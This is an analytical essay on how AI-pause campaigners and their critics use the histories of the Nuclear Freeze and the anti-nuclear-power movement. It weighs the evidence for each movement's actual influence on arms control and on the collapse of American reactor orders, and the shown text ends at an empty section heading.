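# Anti-nuclear movements as a model and a warning for AI safety activism

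## The two anti-nuclear movements and how the AI debate uses them

Two American protest movements of the 1970s and 1980s are called "anti-nuclear". The anti-nuclear-power movement tried to stop utilities from building and running reactors. The Nuclear Freeze, which came a few years later, asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their nuclear arsenals. Some campaigners for a pause in developing the most advanced AI systems cite the Freeze as an example of ordinary people slowing an arms race. Opponents of AI regulation prefer to cite the movement against nuclear power, which they blame for holding back a clean source of energy.

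### Reactors and warheads

The campaigners against nuclear power wanted utilities to stop building reactors and, in many cases, to close existing ones. They feared accidents, radiation and waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years. Their opponents were the utilities, the reactor manufacturers and the federal licensing agency (the Atomic Energy Commission, then from 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission). The campaigners did much of their work through slow legal proceedings. Local groups became intervenors, parties to a reactor's licensing hearing who could present evidence and cross-examine witnesses, and some went on to sue. Other campaigners took the question to state ballots. From the mid-1970s, some also turned to civil disobedience. In 1977, police arrested more than 1,400 people who had occupied the site of a plant under construction at Seabrook, New Hampshire. The movement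 peaked in 1979, when close to 200,000 people rallied in New York after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It stayed strong into the early 1980s.

Garrison Lovely's *Freeze AI!* (2026) traces the Nuclear Freeze to 1980, when Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at MIT, published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". Forsberg asked both superpowers to ban all further testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons and their delivery vehicles. The main opponent was the administration of Ronald Reagan, a longtime critic of arms control who took office in 1981. One of his defence officials said the country could fully recover from an all-out nuclear war in two to four years. Freeze campaigners worked through local ballot questions, public education and the churches, and in June 1982 they brought an estimated million people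 to Central Park in New York. The movement peaked in those years, and the political scientist Michael Heaney describes the anti-nuclear movement as mostly in abeyance since the Cold War ended.

The two movements shared more people than aims. *Dr Strangelove Lives On* (Evangelista, 2026) lists the groups that came together against the arms race in the late 1970s: veterans of the civil rights and Vietnam protests, older "Ban the Bomb" activists, and more recent critics of nuclear power. But Forsberg's ban did not cover civilian power stations, and the Freeze later attracted retired admirals and balanced-budget hawks, who were unlikely to join an occupation at the Seabrook nuclear plant. Opponents of reactors could win one plant at a time, before a hearing board or a judge, whereas the Freeze needed two hostile governments to agree.

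### The Freeze as a model

Writing in *The Nation* in September 2026, Lovely criticizes what he calls the Obsoleting Project, the race among AI companies to replace people with machines. He thinks its opponents can borrow the Freeze's method, a large part of which was the form of its demand, a mutual halt. Earlier disarmament campaigns had often fought single weapons, and Forsberg believed that most people avoided those campaigns because the arguments were technical and the concessions one-sided. People could understand a mutual halt without knowing about missile ranges, and supporters had an answer when someone asked why America should disarm alone.

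Lovely also admires how the Freeze gathered support. Peace activists in western Massachusetts put the question on the ballot in three state Senate districts before there was much of a national campaign, and won in places that had voted for Reagan. The coalition that followed ranged from radical pacifists to mainstream Democrats and labour unions, and Lovely cites the historian Henry Maar, who judged religious groups to be its most significant backers. Reagan unintentionally helped by sounding as if he could contemplate a nuclear war. The votes and crowds that Lovely reports are good evidence that the Freeze was popular, but they don't show how much that popularity influenced either government.

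Irreplaceable, an American nonprofit, goes further. Several climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and labour unions founded the group, which launched in August 2026, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). In announcing a walkout for 20 October, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* invokes the Freeze by name. Experts called a nuclear freeze naive, runs the account, then a million people filled Central Park "and Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink." The call to action follows: "They walked out in 1982. Now it's our turn". (They did not walk out, strictly speaking. 12 June 1982 was a Saturday, and the event was a march and rally.)

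Irreplaceable takes a claim of cause and effect from the Freeze and presents its own protest as a descendant of it. It borrows less of Forsberg's design, which relied on both sides stopping. KQED describes the October demand as a pause during which the public and Congress could set guardrails, and a demand on Congress addresses only one side. Irreplaceable also has broader complaints than the Freeze did, objecting to lost jobs, surveillance and damage to the climate. Its eighteen partner organisations include National Nurses United and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. It also prints warnings from inside the industry, such as the estimate by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade.

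Activists rallied across 50 cities and college campuses that day. KQED reported about two dozen at OpenAI's office in San Francisco, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at one campus north of New York City. These crowds were tiny compared with the one in Central Park, but the comparison is a little unfair because Forsberg's call had been circulating for about two years before that rally, while Irreplaceable was about two months old.

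On 30 November Semafor reported a new campaign by a group that wants to freeze AI development. The next day, in the conservative magazine *National Review*, Rothman (2026) wrote in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* that the campaigners had chosen the Nuclear Freeze as their historical model for success. Rothman is hostile to the campaigners and calls them "dogmatic". His account is decent evidence that they invoke the Freeze, but weak evidence about which of its methods they mean to copy. He accepts the comparison because he thinks it discredits them, and he quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the Freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity."

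PauseAI, an international federation of volunteer groups that dates from 2023, does not seem to model itself on either anti-nuclear movement, judging by its own documents. Its *Theory of Change* argues that governments can ban superhuman AI because they have already banned blinding laser weapons and CFCs (the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer) by treaty. Another PauseAI document, *The Feasibility of a Pause*, gives a longer list of precedents, including the conventions against biological and chemical weapons, the Outer Space Treaty and a United Nations declaration on human cloning. Governments created the list's two nuclear entries, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, before the Freeze existed. PauseAI avoids the dispute over reactors by recommending the agency as a model for evaluating large AI systems whether or not the reader thinks nuclear power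 is overregulated.

The group's fullest account of protest is a 2026 forum post by Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. It starts with a politician who privately agrees that AI is dangerous but does nothing because no voters are pressing for action. Da Rui and Fournes concede that states reached a moratorium on human cloning without such pressure, but argue that AI is different because companies and governments have so much more to gain by carrying on. They draw guidance on building the pressure from the American civil rights movement, the social movement researcher Charles Tilly and the strategist Bill Moyer, who held that a movement needs four kinds of activist. They don't mention either anti-nuclear movement. Moyer developed his ideas partly through work with the Seabrook protesters, but da Rui and Fournes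 use his ideas as a general rule of thumb and don't discuss their origin.

They do agree with Forsberg that a movement has to rally behind a single clear demand. They are warier of coalitions than Irreplaceable is. They want members from across the political mainstream, but united around catastrophic risk, and they keep their distance from general anti-AI feeling because they fear the movement will drift or look hostile to technology itself. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, other activists would copy the climate movement and seek broad public appeal, so even people who want mass protest don't all take the Freeze as their model.

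### Nuclear power as a warning

The other comparison is with the movement against nuclear power. Capelouto (2026), in *Fears about technology causing extinction are not unprecedented*, searched newspaper archives and found parallels between the old debate over nuclear power and its regulation and the present one over AI, along with limits to the analogy. Critics of AI regulation use this history to argue that the fear of nuclear power did more harm than the reactors would have done, and that people are about to make the same mistake with AI.

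They usually blame the precautionary principle, the rule that a possible grave harm justifies restraint before it is proven. Under the mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. A stronger version requires whoever wants to use a technology to show first that it is safe. PauseAI's central demand, a global halt to frontier AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control, is close to the strong version. The standard objection is that restraint can also do harm. For example, a utility that abandons a reactor may burn coal instead, and the smoke kills people.

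Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, made the most sweeping version of this charge in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that the inventors of the precautionary principle meant it to prevent the large-scale use of civilian nuclear power, and he called the result perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. The historical evidence for this account is weak. Scholars usually trace the principle to West German environmental law of the early 1970s, particularly air pollution rules, and West Germany was building reactors at the time. The principle entered international declarations in the 1980s, after American utilities had already stopped ordering reactors. Regulators and protesters could still have reasoned in a precautionary way without using the term. Whether this looser version of the claim is right depends on what actually stopped the reactors.

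Brian Chau, who led a Washington group that lobbied against AI regulation, uses nuclear power as a similar warning in his essay *The Enemies of Progress*. Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress, an organisation that studies and promotes technological progress, is more moderate. He also thinks excessive regulation did much to make nuclear power expensive, but he sees safety as one of the goals of progress. On that view, the history of nuclear power is an argument against bad safety rules, and people who worry about AI do not necessarily oppose progress.

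In 2026 the computer scientist Andrew Ng blamed oil companies instead. He said they spent years creating fear of nuclear energy, the fear stifled the industry, and millions of people died early from the air pollution of other energy sources. He warned that propaganda against AI could lead to similar harm, and he backed a White House proposal to stop individual states from regulating AI in their own ways. His account fits poorly with Andreessen's, because if a rival industry manufactured the fear, the protests were partly a result of that fear and their size is weaker evidence of their power. The oil industry's interests were also more mixed than Ng allows. In the 1970s Exxon had a business making reactor fuel, and Gulf Oil was part-owner of a company that designed reactors.

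Matthew Yglesias, a political columnist, accepts the nuclear history but rejects the general conclusion techno-optimists draw from it. His logic seems right. If Americans were badly mistaken about reactors, it follows that societies can restrain a technology too much, which few people deny. But the conclusion about AI also requires the premise that AI resembles nuclear power more than it resembles leaded petrol, or the CFCs on PauseAI's list, where restraint did a great deal of good. That premise cannot be established from the history of nuclear power.

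Each camp relies on a historical claim that still needs checking. Irreplaceable relies on the claim that the Freeze changed policy. David Cortright (2024), in *Peace Movements and Policy*, more specifically credits the campaigning of those years with victories in Congress against the MX missile and on nuclear testing; Cortright directed SANE, a large disarmament group, at the time. Andreessen and Chau rely on the claim that activism stalled nuclear power. Both claims are about a counterfactual effect, which is the probability of the outcome given the protests minus its probability without them. Establishing the first requires asking what Reagan and the Soviet leadership would have done without the Central Park rally, and establishing the second requires asking how many reactors utilities would have finished if nobody had opposed them.

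## What the record shows about the Nuclear Freeze

The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a nuclear freeze. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf notes in *Did Reagan Win the Cold War?* (2004) that the US government never proposed one. NATO began deploying new missiles in Western Europe in 1983 despite enormous protests there. But by 1991 the superpowers had signed two treaties that cut their arsenals, which a freeze alone would not have done. Historians disagree about how much credit the campaign deserves for the treaties.

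### From a local ballot to Congress

Forsberg started with sympathetic peace groups. In 1979 the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, and several others were promoting a halt to American weapons production alone. She told them most Americans would support a halt if it bound the Soviets too, according to the historian Lawrence Wittner, who interviewed her for *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* (2010). The "Call" followed in April 1980, along with a plan that ran to 1984. The campaign would sign up peace groups, then large interest groups, then try to persuade the general public, and only then take the issue into elections.

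Randy Kehler, who had gone to prison for resisting the Vietnam draft, had noticed an amendment by Senator Mark Hatfield proposing a US–Soviet freeze. He and other local activists collected more than 12,000 signatures to put a freeze question on the western Massachusetts ballot in November 1980. It asked voters to instruct state officials to back a resolution urging the president to propose a mutual freeze. The movement's leaders were dismayed, since a defeat could have ended the campaign at the start. The measure won 59% of the vote. In *A Force to be Reckoned With*, Maar reports that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that Reagan carried the same day.

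The campaign held its first national conference in March 1981 and put its headquarters in St Louis, turning down offers from East Coast peace groups because it wanted to look mainstream. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze. The rally on 12 June 1982 was huge, but nobody seems to have counted the crowd carefully. Wittner puts it at nearly a million. *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (2022), Cortright's review of Maar's book, gives one million in the text but about 750,000 in a photo caption on the same page. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Long March*, the New York Times reported "hundreds of thousands" the next day.

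In autumn 1982, the freeze was put to advisory votes in ten states and won in all of them except Arizona. More than 18 million people voted on it that year, about 60% of them in favour, according to Cortright's 2025 article for the Kroc Institute, a peace studies centre.

Congress took up the idea earlier than the campaign had planned. Hatfield and Senator Edward Kennedy announced a freeze resolution in March 1982, and the organisers felt they had to go along. The House passed a non-binding version in May 1983, after amendments had made it muddled and contradictory. The Republican majority in the Senate defeated a similar resolution. Even Cortright, who thinks the movement succeeded, says the House measure did nothing to restrain the nuclear build-up.

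In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform and nominated Walter Mondale, who supported it. Reagan beat him in 49 states. Maar thinks the defeat did the campaign irreparable damage. Cortright calls this overstated, because SANE and other disarmament groups kept gaining members. But press coverage fell sharply after 1983, and in 1987 the campaign merged with SANE.

### Why so many people could support it

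Many Americans feared nuclear war before most of them had heard of Forsberg. In a Gallup poll of September 1981, 70% thought it was a real possibility. Forsberg's proposal for a mutual freeze offered them a simple remedy. Her "Call" stressed that the two arsenals were roughly equal and that a freeze would keep them so. Maar describes the idea as "at once both conservative and radical". Neither side had to cut its arsenal unilaterally, but both had to stop the whole process of making new weapons.

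This made it easy for organisations with no history in defence policy to sign on. Wittner's list includes the American Nurses Association, the American Association of School Administrators and the US Conference of Mayors. Twenty-five national unions also joined, although organised labour had been fairly hawkish during the Cold War. The Catholic bishops never formally endorsed the campaign, but their 1983 pastoral letter called for a halt in the same words Forsberg had used. The television preacher Jerry Falwell attacked supporters as "freezeniks", but a Gallup poll found evangelicals in favour by more than three to one.

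The demand's simplicity also made it easy to dilute. A member of Congress could vote for a freeze in general and then vote to fund a particular missile. Maar argues that politicians did roughly this, using the idea's popularity to win elections and then compromising on the resolution. Much of the support was also shallow. In a Newsweek poll in spring 1982, 60% favoured a freeze, while 43% had not heard of the campaign.

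### Opinion, Reagan's stance and the treaties

Most Americans supported the freeze. Five polls from 1983 averaged 72% in favor and 20% against, almost the same as in 1982. It is harder to show that the campaign created this majority, because support was already high when national pollsters began asking. In 1980 most Americans wanted more military spending, but from 1983 more of them wanted cuts than increases. Knopf attributes that shift partly to budget deficits and to stories about the absurd prices the Pentagon paid for ordinary equipment, so the Freeze doesn't account for all of it.

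In December 1982, Congress refused Reagan's request to immediately begin manufacturing the MX, a large new missile with ten warheads. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the Freeze and wrote that no modern president had previously lost a vote on a major weapons appropriation. But Congress had only held the money back, and the missile program continued. A separate campaign that ran alongside the Freeze later helped reduce the planned number of missiles from 200 to 50.

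Reagan's language changed less steadily than the movement's admirers suggest. On 16 April 1982, White House aide Red Cavaney advised in a memo that it might be best not to deride freeze supporters, since their beliefs could have moral roots. The next day Reagan said on the radio that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and told those protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you." But in October he said that some people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest freeze supporters, and in November he blamed "foreign agents". The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that the FBI and CIA had no evidence of Soviet control. In March 1983, Reagan used his "evil empire" speech partly to attack the freeze. The administration did stop talking about winning a nuclear war, and by 1984 Reagan was running for re-election as a man of peace.

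Reagan's negotiating stance also changed. Knopf finds that the administration entered arms talks earlier than it had intended, and that when the talks collapsed in late 1983 it worked to restart them quickly. But most observers at the time thought it had designed its opening proposals to produce a stalemate. Under one of them, the "zero option", NATO would cancel its new missiles if the Soviets scrapped all the comparable ones they had already deployed. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that after the public backlash Reagan's officials redefined "strategic stability", a standard idea in arms control, to make their existing policies look legitimate. If so, the administration responded to protest by changing how it justified its policies before it changed its goals.

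In 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated the missiles NATO had deployed in 1983 and their Soviet counterparts. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), covering long-range weapons, followed in 1991. Cortright regards the INF Treaty as a delayed victory because European marchers had carried placards rejecting both sides' missiles. But the treaty came five years after the Central Park rally, when the Soviet Union had a very different leader.

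### Who or what changed Reagan's course

Wittner argues that the movement and Gorbachev limited Reagan's options. He relies heavily on officials' recollections. Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that the White House saw the Freeze as a threat to funding for new weapons and possibly to Reagan's re-election. Wittner also cites the memoirs of George Shultz, the secretary of state, according to which Reagan said in the autumn of 1983 that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

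Maar has better evidence because he used White House memos from the time. In April 1982 the national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". Another aide, James Cicconi, argued that the White House would not co-opt much of the movement unless it adopted the language of a freeze. Officials set up a group to campaign against the freeze and sent speakers around the country. These memos leave little doubt that the White House took the movement seriously. But most of them are about persuasion, and the administration could have borrowed the movement's language to defeat it without changing its own policy.

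The main rival account is that Reagan wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons anyway. Leffler (2018), in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War*, argues that this wish and Reagan's ability to win Gorbachev's trust mattered more than his military build-up. He draws on memoirs, interviews with former officials and a memo from a private breakfast of senior officials in November 1983, where nobody proposed trying to bring down the Soviet Union. Maar objects that historians who portray Reagan as a lifelong abolitionist neglect domestic politics. Reagan's remark in Shultz's memoirs fits both accounts, since abolition seems to have been his own idea but the condition he attached to it concerned political pressure. That autumn he also watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Soviet intelligence meanwhile feared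 that the United States was about to strike first. Because these influences overlapped, nobody can isolate the effect of the marches.

Others credit the build-up. They cite two presidential directives from 1982 and 1983 that set out a strategy of building strength and putting pressure on the Soviet empire. They also cite interviews with Reagan's staff, which The Moscow Times' *Did Reagan Plot the End of The Cold War?* identifies as the main source for Peter Schweizer's book *Victory*. Some Soviet officials also said that Reagan's plan for a missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, convinced them they couldn't compete. Leffler concedes that there are many such statements, but cites contrary testimony from people closer to the decisions. Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev thought the build-up had perhaps played "no role whatsoever". Knopf adds that the Soviets never raised their military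 spending to match Reagan's, though he thinks signs of American vigour helped discredit the Soviet belief that history was going their way.

Gorbachev's importance is hard to dispute. He was the fourth Soviet leader Reagan faced, and the other three signed no arms control treaty with him. The movement's defenders reply that Gorbachev had absorbed its ideas. Wittner quotes a 1988 interview with an American newspaper in which Gorbachev said his "new thinking" had taken in the demands of "various antiwar organizations", and Evangelista traces some of his thinking on purely defensive armies to Forsberg and European colleagues. Gorbachev had reasons to flatter Western peace activists in such an interview, but he also met them often and halted Soviet nuclear tests unilaterally, as they had asked. Knopf suggests a further link. If Washington had refused to negotiate at all, Soviet leaders might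 have hesitated to promote a reformer, and Gorbachev would have found it harder to win support for his reforms. This is plausible, though Knopf offers it as a possibility and cites no Soviet record of such a discussion.

Studying more presidents is one way around the difficulty of knowing Reagan's motives. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) statistically analyzed American willingness to enter strategic arms talks across the Cold War and found that protest was a significant source of decisions to seek them. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the movement's influence, but it concerns the decision to seek talks and offers little evidence about whether they succeed.

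David Meyer, a sociologist of protest, doubts that memoirs and interviews can show whether protests changed policy, because leaders dislike admitting that protesters moved them. In *How to Save the World* he argues for looking instead for policy changes that are hard to explain without the protests. He also argues that the Freeze faded because of how governments respond to protest. Movements grow when experts who are losing an argument inside government turn to the public for help. Government then responds a little, by resuming talks or softening its language, and people stop protesting because the problem seems to be back in capable hands. On this view, the return to arms control in the early 1980s was a real concession that gave Gorbachev room to act, but it also removed the movement's reason for marching.

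There is good evidence that the Freeze made the administration talk more carefully and negotiate sooner. It probably contributed less to the treaties, since they also required Gorbachev and a president willing to trust him.

### Putting a number on it

Charlie Harrison, who has studied protest movements for lessons about AI, estimated that the Freeze protests raised the probability of Reagan's shift by 20 to 40 percentage points and the probability of the later treaties by 5 to 15 points.

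Harrison measures the protests' counterfactual effect, meaning how much they raised the probability that Reagan would change course. Suppose that probability was 70% with the protests and 40% without them. The effect is then 30 percentage points. Harrison originally subtracted the second number from 100% because Reagan did change course, which would give 60 points in this example. A reader pointed out that this was a mistake, because an event can happen without having been certain to happen.

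The result is also different from the protests' share of the credit for Reagan's change of course. If the protests never made a change less likely, the chance that they were decisive, given that Reagan did change course, is 30/70, or about 43%. For the treaties, chances of 60% with the protests and 50% without them would give an effect of 10 points and a one in six chance (10/60) that the protests were decisive.

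The ranges are guesses, and Harrison is open about how little supports them. He spent only a few hours on each case, and he has taken part in AI protests himself. He describes the outcome as Reagan's move towards a "nuclear freeze", but Reagan opposed a freeze throughout. He also says Reagan went from accusing protesters of being Soviet dupes to saying "I'm with you", but Reagan said "I'm with you" first. Neither error invalidates the estimate, but the second makes Reagan's change of mind look more straightforward than it was.

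### Was the freeze a good idea?

Some critics thought the Freeze movement, though influential, was asking for the wrong thing. In a passage quoted in Partisan Review (1986), Krauthammer wrote that a freeze would defeat its own aims by weakening deterrence, delaying arms control and removing the leverage America needed to get real reductions. Reason's *Nuclear Freeze?* (1982) granted for the sake of argument that a freeze could be mutual and verifiable, but objected that it would lock in a large Soviet gain in relative strength. The United States would have to give up the MX, a new submarine missile, two bombers and its cruise missiles.

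The INF Treaty is this side's best example. The Soviets deployed medium-range missiles in Europe before NATO deployed its new ones, so a freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet missiles in place and kept NATO's out. It is hard to see what NATO would then have traded for the removal of the Soviet missiles. Rothman drew on a serious argument when he revived Krauthammer's phrase against AI campaigners in December 2026.

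The campaigners denied that the Soviets were ahead, and they meant the freeze as a first step towards deep cuts. Many also thought that a decade of traditional arms control had produced treaties that merely formalised the arms race, so a freeze would have little progress to delay. If Chernyaev was right that the build-up hardly affected Soviet decisions, it provided less leverage than Krauthammer believed.

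Krauthammer's objection seems fairly strong against signing a freeze in 1982, at least for the missiles in Europe, but it is much weaker against the campaign as a source of pressure. Knopf thinks the policy that worked combined firmness with a credible willingness to negotiate, and that the protesters supplied some of that willingness. The movement may therefore have done the most good by frightening the government, even though the government never agreed to a freeze.

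### From missiles to AI

American hawks opposed the Nuclear Freeze in 1982 because they thought it would preserve a Soviet lead. Despite larger differences between the two cases, an AI pause would face a similar objection. A mutual halt would preserve whatever lead one country had, which would give the country behind a reason to refuse.

The United States had destroyed two cities with nuclear weapons before any treaty limited them, so Freeze speakers could describe what a bomb does and everyone knew it was true. People who want to stop superhuman AI have to act before anyone has seen it. This is a real handicap, but the Freeze suggests they may be able to overcome it, because alarming statements from people in charge can also frighten the public. The movement took off 35 years after Hiroshima, with no new disaster of that kind, largely because officials talked casually about fighting a nuclear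 war.

Governments also owned the weapons. Warheads had no consumer market, and beyond a certain number an extra one was of little use. A more capable AI system can earn money, help with research and write software, so companies and their customers would lose far more from a pause than the public would have lost from a freeze. Government ownership also helped the disarmament campaigners, whose firmest victories in Congress, on the MX and later on nuclear testing, came from cutting off funding. Congress can't defund a private company in the same way. It would have to pass a law restricting what the company does, over the objections of an industry with a great deal to lose, though it could do so without first getting another government's agreement.

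The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* disputed that a freeze would be readily verifiable, and it had a point. Satellites could photograph missile silos and inspectors could count what was in them, but Forsberg's proposal also covered production inside factories. Verifying an AI pause would be mostly like verifying factory production. Large data centres are visible from outside, but a training run for a forbidden model can look like ordinary computing, and a better algorithm leaves no physical trace. Inspectors would need access to the machines themselves.

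The Freeze also had time. More than seven years passed between Forsberg's "Call" and the first treaty, and both arsenals grew more sophisticated for most of that period. Someone who wanted a lower risk of nuclear war could reasonably count resumed talks and calmer language as progress. Partial success is worth less to AI campaigners who believe that a single superhuman system could kill everyone, and according to Meyer, it usually leads a movement's supporters to stop campaigning.

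## Why American reactor orders collapsed

American utilities ordered 37 reactors in 1973 and four in 1975. Westinghouse and General Electric, the two largest manufacturers, took 115 orders between 1970 and 1974 and only 13 between 1975 and 1978, according to The New Atlantis' *A Nuclear Renaissance?*. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause…?* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) points out that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Andreessen and others blame activists for the industry's decline, and the simplest way to check that claim is to look at the order of events.

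### The sequence of events

*Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) counts orders and cancellations across all manufacturers. The table shows its figures beside the events that people most often blame for the collapse.

| Year | Orders | Cancellations | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 15 | 1 | |
| 1971 | 21 | 1 | Calvert Cliffs ruling (July) |
| 1972 | 38 | 5 | |
| 1973 | 37 | 5 | Arab oil embargo (October) |
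| 1974 | 33 | 11 | |
| 1975 | 4 | 6 | |
| 1976 | 3 | 10 | First occupations at Seabrook (August) |

In the Calvert Cliffs case, a citizens' group sued over a plant on Chesapeake Bay, and a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to consider all of a reactor's environmental effects before licensing it. The commission then suspended licensing for 18 months while it wrote new rules, according to Reason's *How We Screwed Up Nuclear Power*, which blames activism and regulation for the industry's decline. But utilities placed 75 orders in 1972 and 1973, more than twice as many as in the two years before. The ruling clearly didn't deter them immediately, though it could have done so later, since they may not yet have known what the new reviews would cost.

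The oil embargo fits the dates much better. Cancellations doubled in the following year, and by 1975 new orders had almost stopped.

Neither the Seabrook protests nor the Three Mile Island accident can explain why orders collapsed, because both came afterward. Orders had been close to zero for more than a year when protesters first occupied the Seabrook site, and utilities had already placed their last order of the era when the accident happened in March 1979. The accident might help explain why orders never recovered. But people had opposed reactors before Seabrook. Pope's *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* describes how residents and politicians in Queens fought a reactor that New York City's utility proposed in 1962. The utility gave up in less than a year. The dates therefore suggest that mass protest didn't cause the collapse, but they don't rule out local campaigns and lawsuits.

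### Hearings, lawsuits and the street

In *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (1979), Linda Cohen, then a doctoral student at Caltech, measured what intervenors achieved in licensing hearings. She studied 116 reactor units whose owners applied for permits between 1966 and 1974, recording who intervened, what they objected to and how the licensing board ruled. Well-funded groups with lawyers won a major concession on only 4% of the issues they raised. Only two of those concessions changed a plant's design, both by requiring the utility to install cooling towers. Local residents who intervened on their own won no major concessions.

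They were much better at causing delay. A well-funded group added about 12 months to the wait for a construction permit. Cohen estimated that each month raised a plant's real cost by a little under 1%, so a typical contest added about 10% to the utility's cost. Objections about catastrophic accidents caused the longest delays, about 18 months, even though the boards consistently refused to rule on them. Cohen argues that nobody had settled how much risk of a catastrophe was acceptable, so the commission examined a plant more closely when someone raised the question.

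These estimates are rough because most of the costs were the utilities' own forecasts, as only about a third of the plants were finished. Intervenors may also have picked plants with real problems, which would have been delayed anyway. More importantly, Cohen compared contested plants with uncontested ones, so she missed the effect of any industry-wide rule that opponents won, which would have raised costs at both.

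This helps explain why Montgomery and Quirk, also at Caltech, reached a much stronger conclusion from some of the same data. They found that the cost per kilowatt of newly finished reactors rose 136% between 1972 and 1976, while construction prices in general rose 49%. They judged that the effects of intervention, in which they included stricter safety standards and the environmental reviews that followed Calvert Cliffs, "dominated the cost picture" after 1970. They argued this from a narrative history and said the data were too poor for a reliable statistical model. So the effect of activism looks like 10% if only contested hearings are counted, and far more if activists are also credited with the new reviews and standards.

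Some evidence suggests that local opinion also mattered. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) reports that pro-environmental attitudes and policies are associated with higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. This is consistent with local opposition raising costs, but the study has no direct measure of opposition and calls its evidence suggestive.

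Activists also worked through state governments. In 1976 Californians voted down a ballot measure that would have restricted nuclear power, but the legislature had just passed a milder law barring new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. Thomas Wellock's *Critical Masses* (1998), which relies on local records and interviews, gives the state's activists a good deal of credit for ending reactor construction there. Wellock argues that they changed what Californians wanted from their energy supply, and that the state then built agencies with the power to reject a utility's plans. In 1978 one utility abandoned Sundesert, a planned desert plant, after the legislature refused to exempt it from the waste law. Sundesert is a good example of activism stopping a reactor, but it came after the national slump in orders.

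There is less evidence that the street protests had much effect. The 1977 occupation did not stop construction at Seabrook. The plant's worst delay came a decade later, when Massachusetts refused to take part in the evacuation planning that federal rules had required since Three Mile Island. The builders finished the first reactor in 1986, its main owner went bankrupt in 1988, and it began commercial operation in 1990. Protesters may have made the state's refusal politically attractive, but so did the Chernobyl accident, and Massachusetts used a legal veto that the protesters did not have.

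### What regulators would have done anyway

Safety rules multiplied in the 1970s. The number of federal guides on acceptable reactor design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and regulators often applied new rules to plants already under construction. Critics call this regulatory ratcheting, because the rules tightened and almost never loosened.

That count comes from the energy analyst Charles Komanoff. In *Nuclear Power* (2026), he recalls telling a huge anti-nuclear rally in Washington in May 1979 that the American industry was finished; he now wants the country to build more reactors. His 1981 book, *Power Plant Cost Escalation*, compared 46 reactors with 116 coal units completed in the 1970s. Between 1971 and 1978, the cost per kilowatt of reactors rose 142% after inflation, compared with 68% for coal plants, even though coal plants were adding expensive pollution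 controls. Reactor costs rose in step with the nuclear industry's total size. Komanoff attributed this to regulation, which he thought was driven less by protest than by the industry's growth. With more reactors running, engineers discovered more faults, and regulators wanted each reactor to be safer so that the total risk would not grow with the fleet.

If he was right, much of the tightening would have happened without any activists. Licensing times also support this view. Montgomery and Quirk found that uncontested permits took an average of 8.7 months for plants that applied in 1966 and 28.3 months for those that applied in 1970. The second figure is shaky because only three of the 1970 cases were uncontested, but the increase is large for hearings at which nobody objected. They used this finding to dispute an earlier study by Irvin Bupp's Harvard–MIT team, which had attributed rising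 costs mainly to intervenors.

J. Samuel Walker, for many years the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, used the agency's internal records to write *Containing the Atom* (1992). It shows that in 1966, years before most Americans had heard of the problem, government advisers worried that a melted core might break through the containment building in the new, larger reactors. In tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, emergency cooling water failed to reach a small model of a reactor core as intended. When the commission held hearings on emergency cooling in 1972, intervenors cross-examined government scientists and brought out doubts those scientists already had. Brian Balogh's *Chain Reaction* (1991) uses similar archives to argue more generally that experts inside the government disagreed first, and that the public movement drew on their disagreement once it leaked out.

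Accidents also led to new rules. In 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the cables that controlled the reactors. The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, cites the fire as a reason to think some of the standards were at least partly justified.

The Atomic Energy Commission did not want to do environmental review on the scale the law required, and a lawsuit forced it to. So activists probably had a large counterfactual effect on environmental review and a smaller one on safety rules, where they mostly sped up or toughened changes that engineers already wanted. Some activists certainly hoped to do more. Palladium's *How America Lost the Atomic Age* quotes the Sierra Club's director saying in 1974 that a campaign about nuclear hazards would supply "a rationale for increasing regulation" and add to the industry's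 costs. The remark is good evidence of his intent, but the number of regulatory guides was already rising.

### An illustration of what delay costs

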